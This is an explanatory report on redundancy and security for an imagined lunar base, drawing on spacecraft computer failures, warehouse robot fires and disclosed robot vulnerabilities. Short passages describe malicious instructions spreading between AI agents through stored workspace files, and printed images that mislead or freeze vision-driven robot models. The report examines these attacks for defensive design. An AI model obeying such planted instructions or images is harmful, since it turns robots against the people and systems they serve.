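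Suppose a human team needs a month to find a usable flaw in one variant of a controller. To defeat a vote designed for *f* = 1, it has to break two variants, which takes two months. AI agents can study all four variants at once and defeat the vote as soon as they have broken the two easiest, so the other two add no delay. Diversity still forces the attacker to find two different flaws, but it no longer multiplies the time.

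Money is therefore better spent making the existing variants hard to break than adding a fifth and sixth of ordinary quality, which would give the agents more easy targets. A small program with a correctness proof may contain no flaw of the relevant kind for the agents to find, however fast they search. Diversity remains as useful as ever against accidental faults, because they don't involve an attacker looking for the weakest variant.

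Robots of different makes can share a further weakness if they run on AI models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies malicious instructions that spread between different AI agent systems through shared channels and stored files. Any system that reads text may follow these instructions. Many agents keep a permanent workspace and load files from it into their reasoning each time they start. If a base restores a robot's program and the robot then reloads an infected file, it is compromised again within seconds. Proactive recovery therefore has to discard or check those files as well, and a robot that loses them may have to learn its way around the base again.

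## The operating record of redundant computers in spacecraft

The attack experiments lasted days or weeks, while spacecraft have depended on redundant computers for decades, in places where replacing one was slow or impossible. Attackers caused hardly any of their faults, but none of the faults were staged, and several defeated redundancy that had seemed ample in the design.

### Four matched computers and a fifth

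Cables and linkages connect a pilot's controls to the wings and tail of a conventional aircraft, but the Space Shuttle put computers in between (Tomayko, 1988, *Computers in Spaceflight*). If all its computers had stopped during launch or reentry, the crew could not have steered.

The Shuttle carried five identical computers. During ascent and reentry, when a fault could leave less than a second for recovery, four of them took in the same data, did the same calculations and sent the same commands. They also cross-checked their results about 440 times a second, according to Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*. If one missed two synchronization signals in a row, the others voted it out.

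United Space Alliance (2007), which ran Shuttle operations, explained that designers chose four computers so that the Shuttle could survive two failures. After the first failure, three computers would remain, and if one of those failed, the other two could still outvote it. By the 3*f* + 1 rule, four computers can withstand only one Byzantine fault at a time. Surviving two failures therefore depended on the failures coming one after the other, and on all the healthy computers seeing the same wrong behavior.

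The original design had no backup for the set of four computers. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, this changed because engineers worried that one software error could affect all four, and that the tight synchronization between them had become very complex. They gave the fifth computer a separate program, developed under a different contract. This program could do much less than the primary one, and NASA's *Data Processing* describes it as a way to reach orbit or return to Earth if the primary software failed during a critical phase. Because the fifth computer was the same model as the others, the backup protected against errors in the primary program but not against a flaw in the hardware design.

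The second program also caused a new problem. On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup and couldn't, which delayed the flight. Jack Garman of NASA later wrote that the backup could not have started properly with the primary software already running in the other four computers. Diverse programs still have to exchange data and agree on the time, so a settlement with two kinds of controller would need to test that connection as thoroughly as either program.

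### Four healthy computers that disagreed

Kevin Driscoll, an engineer who studies Byzantine faults, reported a 2008 case in which all four matched computers came to disagree with one another. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* reports that at 12:12 GMT on May 13, during fuel loading for mission STS-124, computer 4 disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 also disagreed with all the others. Engineers stopped the countdown, and while they looked for the cause, computers 1 and 3 began to disagree with each other.

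All four computers were healthy. The fault was in a box that collected data and sent it to them over a shared cable. A diode in the box had cracked through, which made it act as a capacitor, and some of the bits the box sent came out too small. Whether a computer could still read them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varied with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. Computer 4 probably had the least sensitive receiver and lost bits first. As the crack widened, the bits shrank further and the other receivers lost them in turn.

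A cracked diode caused a Byzantine fault without any attacker. NASA blames the Shuttle's fault-handling software more than the diode. Four computers were enough to tolerate one such fault, but the software's designers hadn't allowed for it. In an earlier laboratory incident, the computers split two against two after a technician fitted the wrong resistors at the end of a data cable. Signals reflected back along the cable and formed a standing wave, which was strong where two of the computers were connected and weak where the other two were.

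Radiation can cause the same problem by disrupting a chip's timing. In many thousands of test runs, researchers bombarded an early communication chip, made for cars and also used in aerospace, with heavy ions. Some of the damaged chips began sending messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted the early messages while chips with slow clocks rejected them, so the network split into two groups that stopped communicating with each other. The protocol required chips in the smaller group to shut down. Sometimes the faulty chip was in the larger group, kept transmitting and split the remaining chips again, until the whole system failed. Later versions of the chip have better protection.

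A settlement robot with a corroded antenna connector could divide the breaker controllers in this way by accident. An intruder could in principle do it on purpose, by turning down the robot's transmitter until only some controllers receive its signal. If the base expels every controller that disagrees with the rest, one faulty or compromised sender could get working controllers expelled until too few are left to vote. It would be safer to expel a controller only when it disagrees about messages from several senders.

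Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis missions, has four flight control modules, each made of two processors that check each other, according to *Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), which quotes an article by Logan Kugler. If radiation makes one processor miscalculate, the pair detects the mismatch and stops sending output. This turns most Byzantine faults in the processors into crash faults. It wouldn't stop an intruder who changed the software, because both processors would then calculate the same harmful command.

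### The backup that failed first

Ariane 5, a European rocket, had two units that measured its position and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. They had identical hardware and software. On June 4, 1996, the rocket's first flight ended after about 40 seconds. An inquiry board chaired by Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reconstructed what happened:

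1. Before launch, a program in each unit aligned its sensors. It went on running for about 40 seconds after liftoff. Ariane 4 had needed this in case of a late hold in the countdown, but Ariane 5 did not.
2. The program calculated a value that depended on horizontal speed. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value grew far larger than it ever had before.
3. About 37 seconds into the flight, the backup unit tried to store the value as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value didn't fit, and nothing in the program handled that error.
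4. The specification called for a unit to shut down after any such error, so the backup did.
5. Within 72 milliseconds, the active unit made the same error and also stopped. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
6. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
7. The rocket turned sideways to the air by more than 20 degrees, the boosters tore away and the self-destruct system fired, as it was meant to.

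In the beta-factor model, β was 1 for this flaw, so a third or fourth identical unit would have stopped at the same moment. A separately written program might have survived, although Knight and Leveson found that such programs fail together more often than they would by chance.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four of them and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and partly because they thought those values either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. There is no evidence that anyone checked this assumption against Ariane 5's planned flight path. The full flight simulations missed the mistake because they used software models in place of the real units. Lions and the board concluded that a ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the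 fault.

The board judged that the order to shut down was the fatal decision. The designers had random hardware failures in mind, after which it makes sense to turn off the broken unit and use the other. Here the order turned off two healthy units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises against letting any sensor stop sending its best estimate.

That seems to contradict Orion's design, in which a computer that may be faulty goes silent. Silence works better when a different machine is ready to take over, but poorly when every machine may go silent for the same reason. In a settlement, the two rules could apply to different equipment. A pressure gauge with an internal error should keep reporting but mark its readings as doubtful, since they are better than none, while a robot arm at a valve should stop. The receiver must also be able to tell a fault message from a measurement,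 which Ariane's main computer could not do.

### One wire to three computers

Eleven years later, the International Space Station lost a set of redundant computers. Space.com's *NASA: Space Station Computer Crash May Extend Shuttle Mission* reports that the station's Russian segment had three computers for guidance and three for command, and that any one could do the work of the others in its set. The computers had crashed before, and restarting them usually fixed the problem.

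On June 13, 2007, all six redundant computers in the Russian segment of the International Space Station lost power. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), which James Oberg wrote from internal NASA reports, equipment that controlled the air stopped, and the station could no longer fire the Russian thrusters that would hold it steady when the visiting shuttle Atlantis left. The crew was in no immediate danger of suffocation. When Atlantis launched, the station had enough oxygen for ten people for 56 days, according to SpaceNews.

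Astronauts had just attached a new section with solar panels, and engineers on both sides thought it might have disturbed the electrical supply. According to a NASA official in Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008), the section was attached about a minute before the failure. The crew disconnected the new panels' power cables, but the computers still wouldn't run properly. Senior Russian officials nevertheless announced that the American panels were to blame.

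The crew then used jumper cables to bypass a device that monitored the power supply, and four of the six computers started working again, as *Tense Day Ends in Some Relief for Space Station* reported. Nobody yet knew why the bypass had worked. Over the following weeks, the cosmonauts took the equipment apart and found that the device's connector pins were wet and corroded. A faulty dehumidifier nearby had been giving off bursts of moisture, and a stream of cold air made it condense on the cables.

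A single corroded wire short-circuited and turned off all three redundant processing units. The wire was a shared safety device, meant to carry a "power off" command that would protect the computers from dangerous surges, but the short triggered the command when there was no surge.

In the meantime, Atlantis used its own thrusters to help hold the station's position. Engineers also prepared to use the engines of docked Russian crew and cargo ships. Before Atlantis left, the station passed a four-hour test in which the repaired computers handed control from one system to another. If it had failed, Atlantis would have stayed at least another day for troubleshooting, according to Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007). Atlantis undocked on June 19.

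Oberg argues that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. That may be too gloomy, since the crew restarted the computers with cables already on board. But Fyodor Yurchikhin, the station's commander, said that the crew had needed to know where to put the bypass and had been only the last link in a long chain of people. Even with that help, the crew went three days without sleep. A Mars crew would have had the cables, but no second spacecraft to steer with and no quick answers from Earth. The permanent repair also used new computer units that arrived on a cargo ship.

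The invented base needs emergency cutoffs for its robots and controllers, and each cutoff could become a single point of failure like this wire. If one cutoff reaches all four breaker controllers, a robot could stop the vote by short-circuiting it or spilling water on it. Each controller should have its own cutoff, run along its own path. The case also shows the value of backups that share nothing with the failed part. A third set of Russian computers on the same wire would have been useless, but a docked ship with its own computers and fuel could take over.

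### How often spacecraft retreat to safe mode

Most robotic spacecraft are designed to enter *safe mode* when something goes wrong. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) describes this as a state in which the spacecraft turns off everything inessential and holds a position that keeps it powered, at a stable temperature and able to receive commands. It then waits for people on Earth to find the problem. This is graceful degradation in two steps, in which the spacecraft gives up science first and keeps power, temperature control and radio for as long as possible.

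Imken and colleagues had earlier collected 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which launched in 1989. A statistical model fitted to these records gives an average of 245 days between entries and about 56 hours for each recovery, so a spacecraft spends about 1 percent of its time in safe mode. But half of the intervals in the model are shorter than about 150 days, and a fifth are longer than 400. More than a quarter of recoveries take over three days.

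Individual missions vary too. Cassini went into safe mode only twice in its first six years or so at Saturn, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. Juno went into safe mode in April 2025, around its 71st close approach to Jupiter, and SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reported its recovery within days. Pujari and colleagues calculated that a cautious planner of a six-year mission to Mars should be prepared to lose between 82 and 85 days, depending on which of three versions of the model is used. Only three missions in a thousand should lose more than that.

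The database sorts causes into environment, hardware, operations, software and unknown. It has no category for an attack, so a successful intrusion would probably fall under software or unknown. The model also treats the entries as independent. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, says this assumption may be unrealistic because one event can lead to another.

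If the base's thirty robots went into safe mode as often as these spacecraft, one would do so about every eight days, and most of the time none would be out of action. The base could easily tolerate that. A solar storm or a bad software update that stopped all thirty at once would be more serious, and averages from spacecraft flying alone don't show how often that would happen.

Safe mode also depends on conditions that don't hold at a base. A probe between planets can drift for 56 hours without hitting anything, and it has no crew to keep alive. A robot that stops in a hatchway is a hazard even if it uses little power. Safe mode is also meant to let people regain control of a malfunctioning machine, and an intruder who can pass for the operator could use it to take control too. A robot in safe mode therefore has to check commands at least as strictly as it does at other times.

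### What 135 flights can prove

Tomayko (1985) gave a projection that the Shuttle's computer system would cause the loss of an Orbiter only four times in a billion flights. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and the computers caused neither of its two fatal accidents. That is a good record, but it is very little evidence for the projection. With no computer-caused losses in 135 flights, one can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of such losses is below about 1 in 45. Confirming a rate of four in a billion with the same confidence would take about 750 million flights without such a loss.

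The 2008 disagreement is another reason to doubt such a projection, which can include only the failures its makers have thought of. The Shuttle's fault-handling software had missed an entire class of failures. The problems with the wire on the space station and the leftover program on Ariane 5 had also been overlooked. In each case, the redundant units were sound, and the weakness was in something they all shared.

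The spaceflight record is therefore much better evidence of how redundant systems fail than of how often they fail. It is also weak evidence about intruders. The diode and the corroded pin happened to be in places where one small fault could affect several computers, but someone with the wiring diagrams could find such places deliberately, and a robot could reach some of them.

### NASA's rules and the hostile component

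NASA has written some of these lessons into its requirements for vehicles that carry people. The standard that NASA (2023) issued as *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* includes the following rules:

- A crewed system must withstand at least one failure without a catastrophe, meaning a death, a permanent disability or the loss of a major part of the vehicle that could cause either.
- Fire extinguishers, breathing masks and other emergency equipment don't count toward this, because they may not be enough to stop a disaster that has already begun.
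- The system must withstand at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even when something else has already failed.
- The crew must have a way to limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously.
- Functions that keep the crew alive must work without contact with Earth.

The standard also warns that redundancy alone doesn't satisfy the first rule. Identical backups may all fail under unexpected conditions, and different backups are useless if somebody cuts the single conduit that carries their power. NASA (2024) has further requirements for missions beyond low Earth orbit, and a May 2024 revision clarified how designers may use autonomy to control hazards.

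None of the failure-tolerance rules in the 2023 standard mentions a hostile act. The standard defines a *failure* as an inability to perform a required function within set limits. A compromised breaker controller would fit that definition, so an engineer could count one hostile component as the one failure that a system must tolerate. But the rule on operators covers only inadvertent actions, and none of the rules requires anyone to consider an intruder who deliberately causes two failures.

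The walls are a particular problem for a base with heavy robots. NASA exempts the main structure and the walls of pressure vessels from the first rule, because a spare hull is impractical, and relies on strong materials and safety margins instead. Those margins will cover a 900 kg rover driving into the wall only if a designer has allowed for that collision.

*Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) explains how to apply the requirements to computers. It mainly covers physical faults, such as wear and radiation damage, with less on design errors. A designer first divides the equipment into *fault containment regions*, which are groups of parts that a single fault could affect, for instance because they share a power line. All the failures within a region count as one. If losing certain functions together would kill the crew, the designer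 has to spread them over at least *f* + 1 regions to withstand *f* failures.

They complain that some designers check only what happens when a part stops working, and ignore parts that do something at the wrong moment. They recommend a written list of the kinds of failure a system is meant to survive, including those in which different computers see different errors. If the Shuttle's designers had listed a fault like the one in 2008, they would have had to show that the software could handle it.

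For a settlement, the most important detail is where the regions end. Hodson and colleagues write that two computers that exchange data usually still count as separate regions if the link between them is electrically isolated. That is reasonable for short circuits, which the isolation blocks, but not for malicious software, which can cross the link as data. The base's four breaker controllers could have separate cabinets, cables and power supplies and still form one region for an intruder if they all run the same software and accept messages over the same network. Hodson and colleagues list shared software as a common cause of failure, but leave each spacecraft program to decide how much of that risk to accept.

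The designer of a settlement could map the regions twice, once for physical faults and once for intruders. The first map might put each of the thirty robots in its own region. On the second, the fifteen robots of make A would be a single region, and so would any machines that accept the same password. To withstand the failure of any one region on either map, the base has to be able to keep working after losing all fifteen at once.

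### Computers for a lunar habitat

Current plans for habitat computers focus on surviving radiation for years without repair. *Enabling Reliable, Fault-Tolerant Autonomous Lunar Habitats with High-Performance Spaceflight Computing* (2026) proposes that habitats use a new NASA processor with 100 times the performance per watt of older radiation-resistant ones. The processor would be able to run AI on site instead of sending data to Earth, with capacity left for the machines to monitor their own condition.

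*Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware* (Reistle and Hamlin, 2026) examines cases where radiation disturbs several redundant computers at about the same time. A disturbed computer usually recovers quickly, but a system can fail if radiation disturbs a second computer before the first has recovered.

If a system needs two of its three computers, and each is upset at random once a day and takes two minutes to recover, at least two would be down together for about three minutes a year. With a 20-minute recovery, that would be about five hours, because making each outage ten times as long makes the overlap a hundred times as long. This estimate assumes that upsets are independent, but a solar storm would raise the rate for every computer in the base at once.

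If the breaker controllers and both makes of robot all use the same excellent processor, a flaw in the chip, like Spectre or Meltdown, affects all of them. The base could keep one slower processor of a different design in each zone, with a separately written program that only runs the air circulation. The Shuttle's fifth computer had a similarly narrow job.

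## Incidents in which one robot or one flaw reached a whole site or fleet

Spacecraft seldom carry more than one or two robots, so the best evidence on how a problem in one robot spreads to others comes from large fleets on Earth. Robots accidentally started fires at two warehouses of the British online grocer Ocado, destroying one of them. Security researchers have also found flaws through which one robot, or the credentials stored in it, could be used to control many others. The evidence for these flaws comes from the researchers' tests, not from known attacks.

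### Two warehouse fires

At Ocado's warehouse in Andover, more than 500 robots drove on top of two dense storage grids and lifted out groceries. Each grid was about 120 meters long, 80 wide and 6 high, and people weren't meant to go inside. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives the times of the Andover fire, based on a review that had access to Ocado's camera footage. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) gives the times of the fire at Erith in London, and Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) gives the cause and extent of the damage.

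| | Andover, February 5, 2019 | Erith, July 16, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 01:41, from an electrical fault as a robot charged | Three robots collided, time not stated |
| Discovery | 02:15, when an engineer saw the fire | Not stated |
| Sprinklers | On at 02:26, then off for five minutes, then on again | On, time not stated |
| Emergency call | About an hour after the start | 12:42 |
| Under control | Announced on February 6, but the fire grew again | 02:17 the next day |
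| Damage | The whole building | Less than 1 percent of the grid |

Early news reports, such as the BBC's *Fire sweeps through Ocado's Andover warehouse*, put the start of the Andover fire at 02:44. That was probably the time of the emergency call, when the fire had already been burning for an hour.

The fault at Andover set fire to the robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* (2019). A system that sampled the air for smoke failed to raise the alarm. After the engineer noticed the fire, Ocado's staff tried to put it out themselves and at one point turned off the sprinklers for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. When they realized it was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service.

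By then the fire was deep inside a grid that firefighters couldn't enter. On the second day it seemed to be under control, as AOL's *Fire at Ocado warehouse brought under control* (2019) reported, but it escalated again late that afternoon, according to a sprinkler industry group quoted by IFSEC Insider. More than 300 firefighters fought the fire at its height, and about 100 residents had to leave their homes in case a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia exploded. The site went back to its owners on February 8, according to Hampshire & Isle of Wight Fire and Rescue Service's *Latest update on the Ocado warehouse fire in Andover* (2019). Ocado put the cost at £100 million, BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reported.

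At Erith, about 800 staff had left before the first fire engine arrived. This fire was also deep-seated, and about 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to get it under control. But it stayed small, and robots were filling orders there again the following week.

### Why one fire stayed small

The best-supported explanation is that staff turned off the sprinklers at Andover, while nothing suggests that anyone did so at Erith. The Andover review team, which could compare the camera footage with data on the sprinklers' output, named the shut-off as a contributory factor. BAFSA, a sprinkler industry trade body, thinks the system could have kept the fire small for many hours if staff had left it on. BAFSA has an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events supports its view.

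The hour's head start probably mattered too. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) finds it hard to imagine how anyone could have prevented the loss. This sounds as if the building was doomed from the first spark, but the report's conclusion makes the judgment depend on the late call and the sprinkler shut-off. Once those had happened, nothing the firefighters tried could save the building. (The fire service was partly judging its own performance.)

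Ocado also removed the plastic lids from its robots and added heat sensors and more smoke detectors between the fires. Ocado Group credits its fire protection measures, many of which followed a 2019 safety review, with containing the Erith fire. Sharecast News (2021) reported that the broker Numis also saw progress in reducing the risk at newer warehouses.

That may be right, but two fires can't prove it. The Erith fire started in a collision during a working day, with hundreds of people in the building, while the Andover fire started at a charger at night. Andover was also a converted warehouse and the first of its kind in Britain. Any of these differences, or luck, could explain why only Andover burned down. If Ocado's changes had no effect and each fire was equally likely to destroy its building, then given that exactly one building burned down, there was still a 50% chance that it was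 Andover. A proper test would count every robot fire at Ocado's sites before and after the changes, including those that staff put out quickly.

### A base has no fire service

A settlement couldn't call in several hundred firefighters, so it would have less time. In the HabSim fires, irreversible damage could begin in less than eight minutes if the fire went undetected. The Andover fire burned more than four times as long before anyone saw it. Even the result at Erith might be a disaster in a small habitat, because one percent of a grid the size of Andover's is 96 square meters, which could be most of a pressure zone.

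Andover depended on one kind of automatic fire detector, and nobody knew it had failed. A base should have a second kind, such as a heat sensor at every charger, with its own power supply. Chargers should also be away from stores and hatches, because a robot that catches fire while charging may not be able to move.

The sprinklers' shutoff switch is harder to design. A crew needs to be able to stop a false discharge before it ruins equipment. But a compromised robot that can reach the switch, or falsely report that a fire is out, could deliberately get the sprinklers shut off during a fire, as Ocado's staff did by mistake. The switch could be limited to stopping the flow for 30 seconds at a time unless a fixed heat sensor shows that the area has cooled.

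Once everyone has left a zone, a base's crew can seal it and let the air out, which Ocado could not do. This starves most fires of oxygen, although a burning lithium battery can supply some of its own. The crew can only seal the zone if no stopped robot is blocking the hatch.

### A robot that can take over the next one

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. One started over Bluetooth and required no password. According to Paganini (2026), who quotes Laflamme's write-up in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, a compromised G1 could use the same method on any other G1 in range.

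The weakness was partly in the robots and partly in a service they all shared. A G1 would give its encrypted secret key to any nearby device that requested it. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot.

Laflamme tested the spread on two robots in one room. The first robot had only one other to infect, so the test can't show whether an outbreak would grow in a large fleet. Bluetooth range, walls and the distance between robots would all affect the spread. Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) mentions an attack by anyone else.

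Unitree responded fairly quickly. Its cloud service began checking ownership in July, before Laflamme published, which breaks the attack as tested. But The Hacker News notes that an attacker who already has a robot's key could still use the rest of the method. The flaws in the robot itself needed new firmware, the software built into the machine. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that a version Unitree released on September 1 blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it.

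A base on the Moon would still be exposed to this kind of flaw if the maker's cloud were on Earth, because the distance would only make an attacker wait a few extra seconds for each key. If the base ran its own copy of the service, the copy would be missing the same check. The base would also need a way to give every robot a new key after a leak, because stolen keys would still work after the service was fixed.

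Robots that look different can also share a flaw. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an earlier Bluetooth flaw, which they too said could spread from robot to robot. It affected two humanoid and two four-legged models from Unitree, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that all four models share firmware. A base that bought humanoids for repairs and four-legged robots for carrying loads might count them as two kinds of robot, but an intruder could attack both through the same flaw.

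An intruder may also be able to lock the operators out. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, which Spain's cybersecurity agency published. One lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and block them from regaining control. The agency knew of no fix. The risk of a lockout is another reason to give each robot a power cutoff that works without its network.

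### One certificate for a whole region

The flaw in Shark's robot vacuums could be exploited from far beyond Bluetooth range. Each vacuum holds a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the Amazon cloud service its owner uses to control it. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* compares this to giving each machine a private inbox. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took a vacuum apart, extracted its certificate and found that it also opened other vacuums' inboxes.

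tokay0, who owned both vacuums in the test, used that certificate to take control of the second one. On models with the necessary hardware, the method also gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

Amazon divides its cloud into 39 regions, and the only barrier was that the certificate didn't work outside its own region. During a full day of listening to a single region, tokay0 picked up over 1.5 million different serial numbers from Shark machines, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Roughly 674,000 of these machines sent a reply linked to the command feature, so they may have been open to the attack. However, tokay0 took over only one of them, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

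SharkNinja, the manufacturer, first heard of the flaw on March 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. It still hadn't fixed the flaw when tokay0 published the method after waiting the customary 90 days, according to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution*. The company later said it had "completely addressed" the flaw, according to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026). tokay0 dates the fix to July 20, 141 days after the first report. SharkNinja made the change in the cloud, so owners didn't have to install anything.

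Suppose the fifteen make A robots in the invented base had certificates with the same defect. If one message server handled the whole base, an intruder with a single certificate could command the other fourteen. With a separate server in each zone, the same certificate would reach only four others. It would reach no other robots if the server let each certificate open only its own robot's inbox. That last measure is the cheapest of the three because it needs only a correct setting and no extra hardware.

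Someone had to open a robot vacuum to extract the certificate. In a base, repair robots would routinely open other robots, and a compromised repair robot could copy any data it found inside. The certificate's secret key should therefore be stored in a chip that can use the key but never releases it. The crew should also revoke the certificates of any robot it scraps, since the discarded robot will be unguarded.

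Shared credentials can cause trouble even when nobody is looking for a flaw. A reader in Brajeshwar's forum thread *Man accidentally gains control of 7k robot vacuums* quotes a news report about an owner whose login for one vacuum also gave access to the cameras, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. The same reader had earlier found that one set of credentials could control every thermostat of a smart thermostat brand worldwide. A forum thread is weak evidence, but the thermostat flaw is a useful warning for a base, because its heating would be on the same network as its robots.

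### What 255 robot flaws have in common

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. It covers disclosures up to November 16. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the group's figures for the 255 records that concern robots specifically:

- An attacker could exploit 167 of them (65.5 percent) over a network, without a login or any action by a user.
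- The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8 percent). For AI software, the share was 90 percent.
- The group judged that 81 (31.8 percent) could have serious effects on physical safety.

Makers may have fixed some of the other 128 flaws without announcing it. But 167 and 128 add up to 40 more than the total of 255, so at least 40 flaws must be both open to a stranger on the network and without a confirmed fix.

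These figures do not count attacks. They also do not measure how many robots are at risk, since one record may concern a laboratory prototype and another a product with thousands of users. VicOne, a security company, helped build the database, and its researchers organize the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*. The company benefits if people worry about robot security, but the records are public and anyone can check them.

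The numbers also depend on which robots researchers can get hold of. Laflamme and tokay0 could work on machines that anyone can buy. Hardly anyone will be able to buy a lunar rover and take it apart, so a rover may have no entries in the database and still have as many flaws as a vacuum cleaner. A settlement would have to pay people to look for its rovers' flaws before launch.

### When the robots share an AI model

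Robots of different makes, with different firmware and separate credentials, can still run the same AI model. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, VicOne researchers demonstrated an attack on a robot dog whose model turned camera images directly into actions. A picture of a boxer made it take up a fighting stance, and a picture of a smiling woman made it form a heart. When a researcher held a flyer with words about combat in large bold type in front of the smiling woman, the robot dog raised its fists, as iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reported.

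The researchers chose both the robot and the flyer, so the demonstration shows only that such an attack can work. VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* describes two other experiments with models of this kind. In one, a printed patch in the camera's view reduced a model's success rate to zero. In the other, a single image froze a model, which then stopped responding to instructions.

One robot that freezes in front of a poster is easy to deal with, but a poster beside the hatch between zones 1 and 2 could affect every passing robot that runs the same model. A compromised robot could put the poster up. No data would pass between the robots, so closing the data links between zones wouldn't help. These demonstrations didn't involve a fleet, and an image that works in a laboratory may fail from another angle or in poor light. The risk is still serious enough to test for before two makes of robot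 count as diverse, because both makers might adapt the same publicly available model and the adapted versions could keep its weakness.

A separate bumper switch can still stop a misled robot from pushing on into someone, but it can't make a frozen robot move.

### When the update carries the attack

An intruder who has compromised a robot can also replace its model. Laflamme lists this among the things someone in control of a G1 could do. If all the robots download their models and programs from one server, an intruder in that server can affect every robot by replacing one file.

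In December 2020 the American software company SolarWinds disclosed that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to its network management program. The updates had SolarWinds' genuine digital signature because the intruders had added their code before the company signed them. SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the updates. The intruders broke into far fewer of those customers' networks.

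The same route may start several steps further back. In October, rootxharsh and iamnoooob (2026) described in *Securing Internet-Critical Software* how they took control of GNU Savannah, a live server that holds the source code of hundreds of free programs, including Bash, which runs commands on many Linux computers. They could have added a hidden back door to Bash at its source, but they left it unaltered, reported the problem and helped the Free Software Foundation fix 26 vulnerabilities in the software that runs the site. Had an attacker found the flaw first, companies that build Linux systems might have included an altered Bash in their own signed updates. It could then have reached robots of both makes, since makers who share none of their own code may still use the same free software.

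Proactive recovery would make a corrupted server more dangerous. The invented base reinstalls the software on one breaker controller every hour. If an intruder has altered the supposedly clean copy, the intruder's software would be on two controllers within two hours, which is enough to defeat the vote, and on all six within six hours.

Each zone should therefore keep its own master copy of the controller software on a device that nobody can change over the network. Spire's randomized builds make it harder to check controllers against a master copy, because two healthy controllers are supposed to have different builds. The base could record the random number used for each build, repeat the build on a separate computer and compare the result with the controller's copy.

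The base can also install updates in stages, starting with one robot of each make and waiting a week before it updates the rest. If an accidental flaw in the update stops those two robots, the other 28 keep working. An intruder's code can stay inactive for that week, so the base also needs separate update servers for the two makes, with different signing keys and administrators.

Waiting also delays security fixes. SharkNinja could protect every vacuum at once by correcting one cloud service, but if a base learned of a flaw like the one in the G1, 28 robots would remain open to attack during the test week. The crew could turn off Bluetooth on those robots in the meantime, if the robots can work without it.

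## Fleet stoppages and how machines can fail securely

When a base learns of a flaw that it can't yet fix, stopping every robot at once may be unsafe. Robotaxis halted in San Francisco in December 2025 because they were waiting for help, and in Wuhan in March 2026 probably because they had lost contact with a server. Stopping was reasonable for any one car, but together the cars delayed an ambulance, fire crews and public transit and blocked main roads. There is no public sign of an intruder in either case.

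### San Francisco's power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for a reply.

For the first few hours this worked. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

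The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a two-hour one. Some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic jams, and the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But Waymo has not told the city how long the stops lasted or where they happened.

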